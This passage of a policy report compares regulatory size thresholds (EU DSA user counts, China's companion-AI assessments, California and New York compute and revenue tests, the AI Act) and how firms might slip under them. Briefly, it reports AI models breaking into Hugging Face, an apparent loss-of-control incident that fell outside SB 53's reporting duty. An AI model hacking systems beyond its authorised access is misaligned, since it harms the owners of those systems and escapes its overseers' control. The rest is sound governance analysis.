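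Adult sites' user numbers are also hard to verify. Pornhub reported about 33 million monthly users in 2023, but the Commission designated it that December. In November 2025, Pornhub's operator told EU judges that the Commission had relied on flawed data (Brandstätter, 2025, *Pornhub asks EU judges to overturn its VLOP status*). Other adult sites cut their published figures after changing how they count. The lower figures may be more accurate, even if the change looks suspicious, because raw traffic data can overstate the number of people. A site that counts devices will report 50 million users if 25 million people each visit on a phone and a laptop. Counting people would correctly halve the figure and take the site below the threshold. Many people visit adult sites without an account and in private browsing mode, so neither the company nor the Commission can easily find the true number.

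The only 2026 ruling on an adult site's designation also favoured the Commission. On 14 October, the General Court dismissed a challenge by Technius, the Cypriot company behind Stripchat (Baldari, 2026, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*). The Commission had already released Stripchat from the strictest tier, but the court held that Technius still had an interest in the case. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty and equal treatment among the issues, so another company had failed to persuade the court that the threshold was too vague or unfair.

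Companies count users by different methods, some have published lower or vaguer numbers near the threshold, and courts have so far let the Commission override a company's figure. Deliberate false reporting is only a suspicion. Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, counts about €870 million in DSA fines up to August 2026, imposed on X, Temu and AliExpress, none of them for a false user count.

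### China's assessments at launch and after growth

China's rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, such as companion apps, took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The draft required a provider to carry out a security assessment when it launched such a service, again when the service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and after any major technical change.

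These thresholds are far lower than the EU's. A hundred thousand people are about 0.007% of China's population, whereas the DSA's strictest tier starts at 10% of the EU's. A companion app with 5,000 users would need only the launch assessment, while one with 150 million would have passed the second threshold long before reaching that size.

Using two numbers also makes the threshold harder to avoid. An app that lets people chat without an account has few registered users, but its monthly users still count. An app that many people try and abandon may have few monthly users but a million registrations.

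Under the draft, providers must examine how many people use the service, how long they spend on it, how old they are, and how well the service recognises users in danger and passes them to a human. A provider has hardly any of this information on launch day but much more later, so a second assessment makes sense.

The launch assessment applies at any scale, so it avoids the delay that kept ChatGPT out of the DSA's strictest tier. But it is also a fixed cost that the smallest companies must pay before they have any customers. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much work the assessment takes. A two-day review of how the app responds to suicidal users would be worthwhile for almost any companion app, while a $2 million test would put most small developers out of business.

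The draft also requires training data to reflect "core socialist values", so the assessments serve political control as well as safety. Another government could copy their timing without the political content. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether the second assessment finds problems that the first one missed.

The provider counts its own users here too, but the draft requires app stores to check whether an app has had its assessment, and regulators could draw on the stores' rough download figures. A company could still keep each app below 100,000 monthly users by splitting one companion service into twelve apps with 90,000 each. It would gain less from this than under a law that exempts small services completely, because each of the twelve apps would need a launch assessment.

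### California's million visitors

California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, applies to companies that make a generative AI system with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The law covers images, video and audio, but not text. A covered company must put a hidden label in the content its system makes, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool that checks whether the system made a given file.

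The company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and doesn't have to report the number to anyone. The Act doesn't define a visitor or a user. It requires the system to be publicly accessible in California but doesn't specify whether all million people must be there or whether one busy month is enough. A company whose image tool had 1.2 million visitors in March and 50,000 a month for the rest of the year could argue that it wasn't covered. A company with 3 million visitors worldwide and 200,000 in California could try a similar argument.

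"Visitors" is a broader term than the DSA's active users because it includes people who open the site and leave. Visitor counts are also easier to check, since outside firms estimate website traffic. Those estimates don't cover apps or models that other companies use through their own software.

Small image generators have a weaker case for exemption from labelling than from long risk assessments. Once a developer has built the labelling feature, each further label costs almost nothing, and small companies can use shared technical standards and free software. An unlabelled fake from an obscure tool can also reach as many people as one from a famous tool, because it spreads on social media. A generator's user count is therefore a poor guide to how many people its images will deceive.

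Most of the "nudify" sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted would be below California's threshold. A label wouldn't undo the harm to the person in the picture, but it could help them prove the picture is fake. Site owners who already ignore the law might not add labels anyway.

California has partly dealt with this by regulating distributors. Starting in 2027, the 2025 amendment bars websites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly providing ones that don't add the required labels. This duty has no minimum number of users, and it reaches some small developers through the large sites that host their models.

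### The AI Act's 10,000 business users

Under the AI Act, the number of business users a general-purpose model has can affect which duties apply to it. The Commission can impose the Act's stricter duties on a model if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced ones. One factor it should consider, listed in an annex, is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Commission must presume that it does once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

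Reaching 10,000 business customers doesn't start any duty by itself. The Commission still has to weigh the other items, such as the model's size, its abilities and the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no minimum. Developers must notify the Commission when their training compute passes a separate threshold, but not when they reach this one, so the Commission would need to ask for the number of business customers.

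The big advantage of counting business customers instead of app users is that the count shows roughly how many products depend on one model, so it can show when a single mistake would spread through thousands of companies. A developer also knows how many businesses have accounts with it, and would find it hard to claim otherwise because it bills them.

But the number of business users is a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. If 10,000 firms with ten staff each use a model for their own paperwork, it triggers the presumption with 100,000 users. A model that one phone company builds into an assistant for 100 million people has one business user, and a chatbot sold only to consumers has none. In the last two cases, the Commission would have to rely on the number of end-users or on the model's capabilities.

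Open-weight models may also escape rules that count registered users, because a business that downloads a model from a public site doesn't have to register with the developer. The developer could have 50,000 business users but only a few hundred registered ones, who pay for help or hosting.

### Agents and products built on another company's model

The four laws differ in who does the counting and what they count.

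| Law | Threshold | Who counts | What counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, for search engines | 45 million a month in the EU | The company, but the Commission can use other evidence | A person who sends a query and sees results |
| China's rules for human-like AI (draft text) | 1 million registered or 100,000 a month | The provider | A registered or active user |
| California's AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million a month | The company that makes the system | A visitor or user, undefined |
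| AI Act, reach criterion | 10,000 in the EU | Nobody routinely; the Commission can ask | A registered business |

The laws differ most for products built on another company's model. In the earlier example, 1,000 companies each sell a chatbot to 5,000 people, and all the chatbots run on the same model. Under the DSA, each chatbot that qualifies as a search engine is a separate service with 5,000 users, so none comes near the threshold of 45 million. If the chatbots were companion apps in China, all 1,000 would need a launch assessment, but none would reach the second threshold.

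California's law puts the duty on whoever made the system. The 1,000 products have 5 million users in total, well over the 1 million threshold, but the law doesn't specify whether people who use a system through another company's product count. If they do, the model's developer must build in the labels and require its business customers by contract to keep them working. If it learns that a customer has removed them, it must cancel that customer's licence within 96 hours. This divides responsibility well, because the developer can add the labels once for every product and only the app companies can switch them off. Under the AI Act, the same developer would have 1,000 business users, a tenth of the number the presumption requires.

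AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are harder to fit into a count of people. The DSA lets companies leave out bots if they can identify them without extra tracking. This rule made sense when most bots were copying web pages or sending spam. Suppose a person asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes, and the agent compares 300 listings on a marketplace. The marketplace may treat the agent as a bot and count nobody, even though its listings and rankings determined what the person bought. If many shoppers switched to agents, a marketplace could drop below 45 million users while selling just as much.

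Companies that sell agents will have small user counts for a different reason. An insurer might use one agent to handle 2 million claims a year, with twenty staff supervising it. The AI Act's reach criterion would count one business, and counting the people who operate the system would give twenty. None of the four laws counts the 2 million decisions or the people whose claims the agent rejects. The company's logs would be a better source than a list of users, because they normally record each task.

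## AI laws that count computing power or revenue

Governments that want to examine the most capable models before release have usually counted the operations used to train a model instead of its users. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York chose 10²⁶ and added a revenue threshold for their heavier duties. But developers can now build leading models with less than the two states' computing threshold, and a company can have a dangerous model or millions of users without earning much money.

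### How developers estimate training compute

Most estimates start with *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × P × T,

where P is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text and T is the number of fragments in the training data. A developer that plans to train 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion fragments can expect to use about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

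An outsider can check that figure against the hardware. Suppose the developer rents 25,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that. Together, the chips would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to the first estimate. The company that rents out the chips has billing records that can support this calculation.

The formula leaves out *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. The developer has to add those operations separately. In this example, another 12% more operations would push the total past 10²⁶.

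A count of operations is useful to a regulator only if it indicates what the model can do. The evidence that it does comes from *scaling laws*, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes as the predictable relationship between a model's performance and the compute, data and parameters that went into it. Scaling laws compare models built in similar ways, so they don't imply that 10²⁶ operations will produce the same abilities in 2026 as in 2023.

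### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less compute. If the presumption stands, the Act's stricter duties apply, including evaluation and incident reporting. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above the threshold at the end of 2024. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, but Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the one in force in September 2026.

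California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has two thresholds. A developer that trains a *frontier model*, defined as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish and follow a safety framework.

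California hasn't replaced these rules. Two newer laws create a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and a registry of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends going much further, with baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. These were still proposals when the governor released them on 18 November.

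Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to substantial revisions, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revised Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it can apply to developers based elsewhere.

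The revision also changed which developers count as large. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that developers originally qualified by spending more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Yet the New York State Senate's text of the amended law still calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which a company's revenue measures only indirectly at best.

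| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Duties above it | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Transparency reports, incident reports | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Revenue threshold | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Main extra duty above it | None | Published safety framework | Published safety framework |
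| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Begins 1 January 2027 |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that New York copied California's split between frontier developers and large ones. New York went further in one respect, by requiring large developers to identify themselves in a disclosure statement. A large developer that fails to file one can owe $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The list will let outsiders see which companies consider themselves covered, which they couldn't do under New York City's law on hiring tools. Illinois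 has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A company that exceeds every size threshold may still not have to report an incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason was probably the amount of harm rather than the amount of compute, because SB 53 treats the loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

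### What Anthropic's figures mean for SB 53

Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a disclosure the company released with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by its chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and reports that the company clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

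That clarification matters because SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. Pre-training alone could have fallen below the threshold even if the legal total was above it.

How to count computing power is still open to some disagreement when a developer builds one release on another. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, releases the result, then trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it under a new name. SB 53 requires counting from the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations rather than 2 × 10²⁵, and the new release is a frontier model. Anthropic's statement doesn't make clear whether the company counted every earlier stage.

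If Anthropic's totals match the legal count, most of its 2026 models aren't frontier models under SB 53. The law wouldn't require a transparency report when Anthropic released one of these models, or an incident report if the model caused a disaster. Anthropic could still be a large frontier developer because of a single bigger model, but its legal duties under the safety framework would concern its frontier models. It may choose to apply the framework to its other models too.

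Anthropic's word "most" leaves room for some models above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, though this is an outsider's guess. SB 53 may therefore still cover the most capable Claude models while missing others that were at the frontier only months earlier.

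This weakens the law even if Anthropic behaves well. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If capable models fall below the threshold, the state will collect less of that evidence, and most of it will be about the biggest models.

The EU's lower threshold has held up better than California's. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is just below California's threshold but at nine times the EU's. Anthropic didn't give a training compute total for each Claude model, so some could be below both thresholds, but the Commission can designate those individually.

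Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, is a more direct measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that each lab set limits based partly on loss and promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in how well they write code. A legislator would also have to specify which text to use for measuring it. For now the proposal covers only voluntary commitments, not legal duties.

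### More capability from the same count

Ordinary progress makes a fixed compute threshold weaker each year. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ / gᵗ

after t years. If g is 3, a model with the same ability needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. It would be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

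Developers can also reduce training compute by reusing existing models or by having the model do more computation when it answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much each technique reduces it. The table applies their estimates to a model that would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train from scratch.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Operations still needed |
|---|---|---|
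| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times | 2 × 10²⁵ or more |
| Enlarging a smaller trained model | 20–76% | 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Much heavier computation per answer | About 100 times | About 2 × 10²⁴ |

These estimates are rough, because they come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

The best-known way to learn from an existing model is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model gains abilities that took the larger one far more computing power to acquire. An explanatory passage of the AI Act counts the operations used to generate training data. This covers producing the larger model's answers but not training that model. Pistillo and Villalobos also find the Act unclear on whether reuse counts when the original model was below the threshold.

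New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that had similar abilities to a frontier model and cost more than $5 million in compute. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the act defined distillation broadly. The revised definition, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out, relies on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Matching California made compliance simpler, but New York gave up one of the few provisions that dealt with cheap copies of expensive models.

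Fine-tuning is a smaller problem. Pistillo and Villalobos found that it produced a statistically significant gain of about 2% once it used 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They recommended counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. SB 53 has no such minimum and counts all of the developer's own fine-tuning compute.

Computation used to run a model, called *inference*, is the hardest kind to fit into a training threshold. A model can try a problem hundreds of times and pick the best answer, or work through a long chain of reasoning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. Ansari gives a similar example, in which extra inference lets a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶, and finds that none of the major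 training thresholds accounts for inference.

But the extra computing power this method needs grows with use. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁵ operations and the heavier method takes 10¹⁸. Cutting training from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴ saves almost 10²⁶, and the heavier answers use up that saving after about 100 million questions. If each user asks ten questions a day, the chatbot with 150 million users reaches that number in under two hours, while the one with 5,000 users takes about five and a half years.

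A company with many users has more reason to pay for heavy training than a company with few, so a training threshold will tend to miss little-used models. This hardly matters for harms that grow with use, but it matters a great deal for help with building a weapon, the main danger that compute thresholds are supposed to catch.

### Whether companies are avoiding the thresholds

All of these techniques save money, so using them doesn't show that a company is avoiding the law. A developer would want to halve its training bill even if no threshold existed. A company avoids the law when it chooses a method because of the threshold, such as splitting a training run to keep the official count low or accepting a worse model to stay under 10²⁶ operations.

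Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could avoid a compute threshold, but neither they nor Ansari document a company that has. Anthropic's figures aren't good evidence of avoidance. A company trying to escape SB 53 would probably stop just short of 10²⁶ operations, as French firms declared 49 employees to stay below a threshold of 50, yet many Claude models used considerably less. Keeping those models small would also gain Anthropic little if even one larger model made it subject to the law. Too few developers are near the threshold to measure whether they cluster just below it, so a case would probably be discovered only through internal documents or a whistleblower.

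An untested model is equally dangerous whether its developer stayed under the computing threshold because it trained efficiently or because it wanted to avoid the law, but the two cases need different remedies. Legislators can address avoidance by counting related training runs together. Real efficiency gains would still keep some models under the threshold, and covering those models requires a lower threshold or a different trigger.

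### The case for compute, and the best reply

Transformer defends compute thresholds as a way to catch dangers that no model has yet shown, such as serious help for an amateur who wants to build a biological weapon. If today's models can't give that help, the first one that can will probably be among the next generation of large models. A regulator can set the threshold just above the current generation, test every model that crosses it and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing. The law would then restrict only models that did badly in the tests. Heim and Koessler make a similar case in their GovAI paper.

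Testing only the largest models saves a great deal of money. Suppose developers release 1,000 new general-purpose models a year. Even at The Future Society's lower estimate of €824,000 each, testing them all would cost €824 million, while testing the 20 largest at €1.4 million each would cost €28 million. The developers of those 20 can probably afford the tests, since they have just paid for very large training runs.

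Companies seem unlikely to evade a compute threshold by training models in secret. Transformer argues that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, given the chance of getting caught. That is reasonable for the largest training runs, but a company that needs less compute can stay below the threshold without lying.

The best reply is that a filter must let few dangerous models through, and the compute threshold now misses some at the frontier. Restricting models only after bad test results spares harmless large models, but it doesn't catch a dangerous small model that nobody tested. Transformer anticipated part of this objection in 2024 and suggested counting reinforcement learning or inference too, or extending the law to any model with abilities similar to those of a model above the threshold. An early draft of SB 1047 took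 the second approach, using a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024 as its standard.

A rule like that would keep up with progress, though Transformer admits that it is "a bit of a fudge". A developer may not know before training whether its model will meet the standard. Some testing is needed to find out, so the law loses part of the simplicity that made a compute threshold attractive.

The other remedy is to lower the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP came up in debate over federal legislation in November 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it could burden smaller companies and help better-funded rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but Anthropic's figures suggest that most of its 2026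 models used less than ten times that threshold. Sacks is still right that a lower threshold would cover more companies, including small developers with less money for tests than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The case for revenue, and the best reply

Appenzeller and Perault, writing for a16z, favor revenue thresholds partly because training costs are hard to assign to one company. If a startup spends $10 million improving a model that cost another developer $40 million, the startup's cost could be counted as $10 million or $50 million. They also estimate that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes before the final training run, in data work, experiments and failed attempts. A $100 million cost threshold could therefore cover a fairly small company, depending on which of these expenses count.

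Revenue is much easier to establish. Companies already calculate it for investors and tax authorities, and a company at California's $500 million threshold normally has its accounts audited. Revenue is also a rough guide to who can pay. A $2 million test would cost that company 0.4% of its annual revenue, but would cost 40% for a company at the $5 million threshold in the Colorado proposal that Appenzeller and Perault criticise. They concede that substantial revenue can overstate what a young company can afford, because training is so expensive.

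Market reach and revenue often rise together. At $20 a year per user, the chatbot with 150 million users earns $3 billion and the one with 5,000 earns $100,000. But if the large chatbot were mostly free and earned less than $3.33 a year per user, it would fall below a $500 million revenue threshold while still causing the same 1,500 injuries a year.

New companies can also avoid SB 53's duties for large developers, because the size test is based on revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that launches in January and earns $600 million by September doesn't count as large until the following January. A research lab that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, so it doesn't count as large however dangerous its models are.

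A developer that gives away an open-weight model may earn nothing from the thousands of products built on it. Meta would still exceed a revenue threshold because of its advertising business, while a startup that released an identical model would not, even though users of the two models face the same risk.

A revenue threshold on its own, like a headcount threshold, also covers companies for which AI is a sideline, such as a car maker with a small customer-service chatbot. SB 53 avoids this by applying its revenue test only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

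A threshold set too high can also defeat a law's purpose. Appenzeller and Perault suggest borrowing thresholds from competition bills, such as $550 billion. But in 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned close to even the Texas proposal's $100 billion, so a law with that threshold would have exempted both along with the startups.

The strongest argument against the a16z position is that the need for a test depends on what the model can do and how many people it reaches, whereas revenue measures the developer's ability to pay for one. A developer that can afford to train a model from scratch with 10²⁶ operations can usually afford a €1.4 million evaluation, whether the money came from customers or investors. Appenzeller and Perault are right to worry about shared models, since a startup shouldn't become a frontier developer by making a small change to someone else's model. But California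 already guards against that by counting the computing power the developer itself used. This creates a different gap, because two unrelated companies could each put 6 × 10²⁵ operations into the same model and neither would be a frontier developer.

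## Ways to combine duties for everyone with duties that grow

User counts can arrive too late, and compute and revenue thresholds miss models that are cheap to train and free to use. Legislators can narrow these gaps by giving every provider a few light duties and creating more than one way for heavier duties to apply. Each addition has drawbacks, and some don't address providers that have no users to count.

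### A few duties for every provider

Incident reporting works well as a uniform duty because its cost rises with the harm. Bommasani and colleagues note that a company pays only when something goes wrong, and that the law can require more documents for more serious incidents. Suppose each report costs $1,000 in staff time. The chatbot company with 5,000 users would file one report every twenty years, at an average cost of $50 a year. The company with 150 million users would file 1,500 reports a year and spend $1.5 million. Both would pay one cent per user a year without the law having to set a size threshold.

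A yearly declaration of what system a provider offers and how many people use it would also be cheap. If 10,000 small companies each spent an hour on the form, at $50 an hour, it would cost them $500,000 in total. Giving them all a quality management system would cost at least €1.93 billion. Drug law doesn't require 503A pharmacies to file incident reports or a yearly declaration.

Companies may still fail to report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. They would start with a narrow list of harms and also let users submit reports, which would help the regulator notice what companies leave out. Handling the reports can also be expensive. The US cybersecurity agency could spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents.

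They also suggest that a developer that tests its system well before release and publishes a summary could be exempt from mandatory reporting. That seems like a mistake, because even 10,000 tests without a failure can miss one that would hurt people every day in a widely used system, and a regulator would learn about it from incident reports.

### Duties that rise gradually

Most risks change smoothly with size, but a threshold makes the duty jump. In the earlier example, a $2 million test that began at 200,000 users made growth unprofitable until a company reached 300,000. Suppose the law instead required a company to spend $2 on testing for each user above 200,000, until the bill reached $2 million at 1.2 million users. A company that grew from 200,000 users to 250,000 would pay $100,000 for testing, and its earnings after that expense would still rise from $4 million to $4.9 million.

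If the cost of a duty rises evenly from zero at N₁ users to F at N₂ users, growth stays profitable as long as

F / (N₂ − N₁) < m,

where m is the yearly profit per user. At $20 per user, the rise has to be spread over more than 100,000 users. A company that earned only $2 per user would gain nothing by growing from 200,000 to 1.2 million, so the rise should be slower in markets with thin profits.

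A gradual duty results in weak testing for mid-sized developers. If $2 million buys 10,000 test conversations, $100,000 buys 500. By the 3/n rule, 500 conversations without a failure rule out failure rates above 0.6%, while 10,000 rule out rates above 0.03%. Yet a company with 250,000 users is already large enough to justify the cost of the full test. Some duties can't be divided at all, since a developer would learn very little from a twentieth of a test for help with biological weapons.

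A gradual duty doesn't stop companies from underreporting their users either. A company with 1.2 million users still saves $2 million by reporting 200,000. But honest companies near the old threshold no longer lose money by growing.

### Several triggers, any one of which is enough

A law can impose a duty on a provider that crosses any one of several thresholds. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use this rule to decide who should have access to a system. They rate the system on its capability, its autonomy, the setting in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating determines its tier. Their autonomy scale runs from systems that only answer prompts to ones that can acquire resources or start further agents, so a model with modest test scores can still reach the top tier if it acts alone for long periods.

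A law would miss fewer providers if its duties applied to those that cross any one of several thresholds, rather than only to those that cross them all. Suppose compute, revenue and user thresholds each miss 30% of the providers that should face a duty, independently of one another. Applying the duty to providers that cross any of the three would miss 2.7%, while requiring them to cross both the compute and revenue thresholds, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, would miss 51%.

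The true figure for alternatives would be worse than 2.7%, because a small, efficient developer is likely to be below all three thresholds. False alarms also add up, since three thresholds that each wrongly covered 5% of harmless providers could together cover about 14% of them.

Different triggers can impose different duties. In comments on a draft of the California report, LawAI argues that a policy on discrimination and one on cyberattacks concern different systems and so need different criteria for whom they cover. For instance, a hiring tool could require an audit once it has made a certain number of decisions, while a model could become subject to security duties based on a test of its hacking ability.

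One possible trigger for added duties adjusts as AI improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators wouldn't need to keep updating a numerical threshold. But a model would drop out of the definition once it fell more than a year behind, even if it could help someone build a weapon just as well as before.

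### Designating a provider below the threshold

However many triggers a law has, some dangerous provider will fall below all of them. The EU's AI Act deals with this by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A scientific panel can also formally alert the Commission to such a model. This would help with a capable model that cost little to train, provided the experts could find out what it can do.

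Designation is slow when the company disputes it or the law is unclear. The Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI published a user count far above the threshold. A discretionary power also makes planning harder, because a startup can't use a numerical threshold to tell whether it will owe the heavier duties next year. Officials might spare a favoured company or target an unpopular one. A law could limit these problems by listing the grounds for designation and setting a deadline for the decision. It could also require incident reporting and secure storage of the model while the decision is pending.

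### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-based regulation* attaches duties to a company because of what the company is or does, and covers its activities as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes it for the largest AI developers. As an example, the rules could apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a new laboratory with a huge budget would be covered immediately, whereas SB 53's revenue test would not cover it until its revenue was high enough.

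One argument for company-wide rules is that it is hard to define a model. Developers can fine-tune an old model, combine several models or connect one to new tools, so a law that requires a disclosure for every new model has to define when a change creates a new model. A company-wide rule could instead require disclosures at regular intervals, and another before any major decision likely to add dangerous abilities, whether or not the company calls the result a new model.

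Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any single model. A developer can fail to protect an algorithm that would let a rival build powerful models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It could also combine hundreds of small models into one capable system, though each took little compute to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making dangerous abilities the trigger for duties, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

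They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank fails, and contrast them with drug companies, whose products don't usually change after shipment. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a drug's safety also depends on how its maker operates. The New England Compounding Center's steroids, for example, were dangerous because of how the pharmacy ran its clean rooms. Drug law regulates factories as well as drugs for this reason.

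A trigger based on AI spending would exclude a car maker with a chatbot, which a headcount trigger would cover. But Bommasani and colleagues' objection that small organisations can build influential models would still apply, because a developer that built a frontier model for $200 million would have no duties under the spending trigger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar objection. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the biggest companies won't be enough, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. They still expect rules for the biggest companies to remain necessary, because the most advanced models will bring new risks first.

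A hybrid they mention might suit California. A law could cover all of a developer's activities once it had trained a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that number, but one model above it would bring the rest under the law. A developer whose models all fell below it would still not be covered.

### Adding up use

Any threshold based on size gives companies a reason to split. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this. US labour law, for instance, can treat nominally separate companies as one employer if they share owners, managers and control over staff, and banking law has tests for common control. They expect splitting to be obvious among frontier developers because there are so few. It would be harder to spot among thousands of small app companies, where a regulator would need ownership records to learn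 that twelve companion apps belong to one person.

Adding up use across unrelated products addresses a different problem. Counted together, the 1,000 small chatbots built on one model would have 5 million users, enough to justify testing the shared model.

The total would count some people several times. If everyone used two of the chatbots, 5 million accounts would mean 2.5 million people. That matters little when a threshold is in the millions and the aim is only to find models with wide reach. Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. Many model developers sell their own chatbots, so an app company would be reporting its growth every month to a supplier that is also a rival. App companies could instead send their counts to the regulator, which could tell the developer only whether the total had passed the threshold.

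### Who has to prove the count

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that compute rules in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. User counts have much the same weakness.

Fines alone may not keep small companies honest. The company with 250,000 users saves $2 million by reporting 200,000. If the regulator catches one such company in ten, the fine has to exceed $20 million, four times the company's annual revenue, to make underreporting unprofitable. A cheaper method is to make the company prove that it is below the threshold, as the General Court in effect did with Zalando. Toh and Jain apply a similar idea to safety. If a developer hasn't shown that its system is safe, a regulator could place the system one tier higher until it does.

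The rule rewards good records, but some records are sensitive. A company whose mental-health chatbot lets people talk anonymously would have to start asking users who they are, or risk a duty meant for a much larger service. The law could accept an estimate from an independent auditor, who might sample the logs without keeping names. It could also apply the presumption only when outside evidence, such as website traffic, suggests that the company is near the threshold. Without that limit, a hobbyist with 300 users and no records could face a $2 million test.

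### A delay before duties lapse

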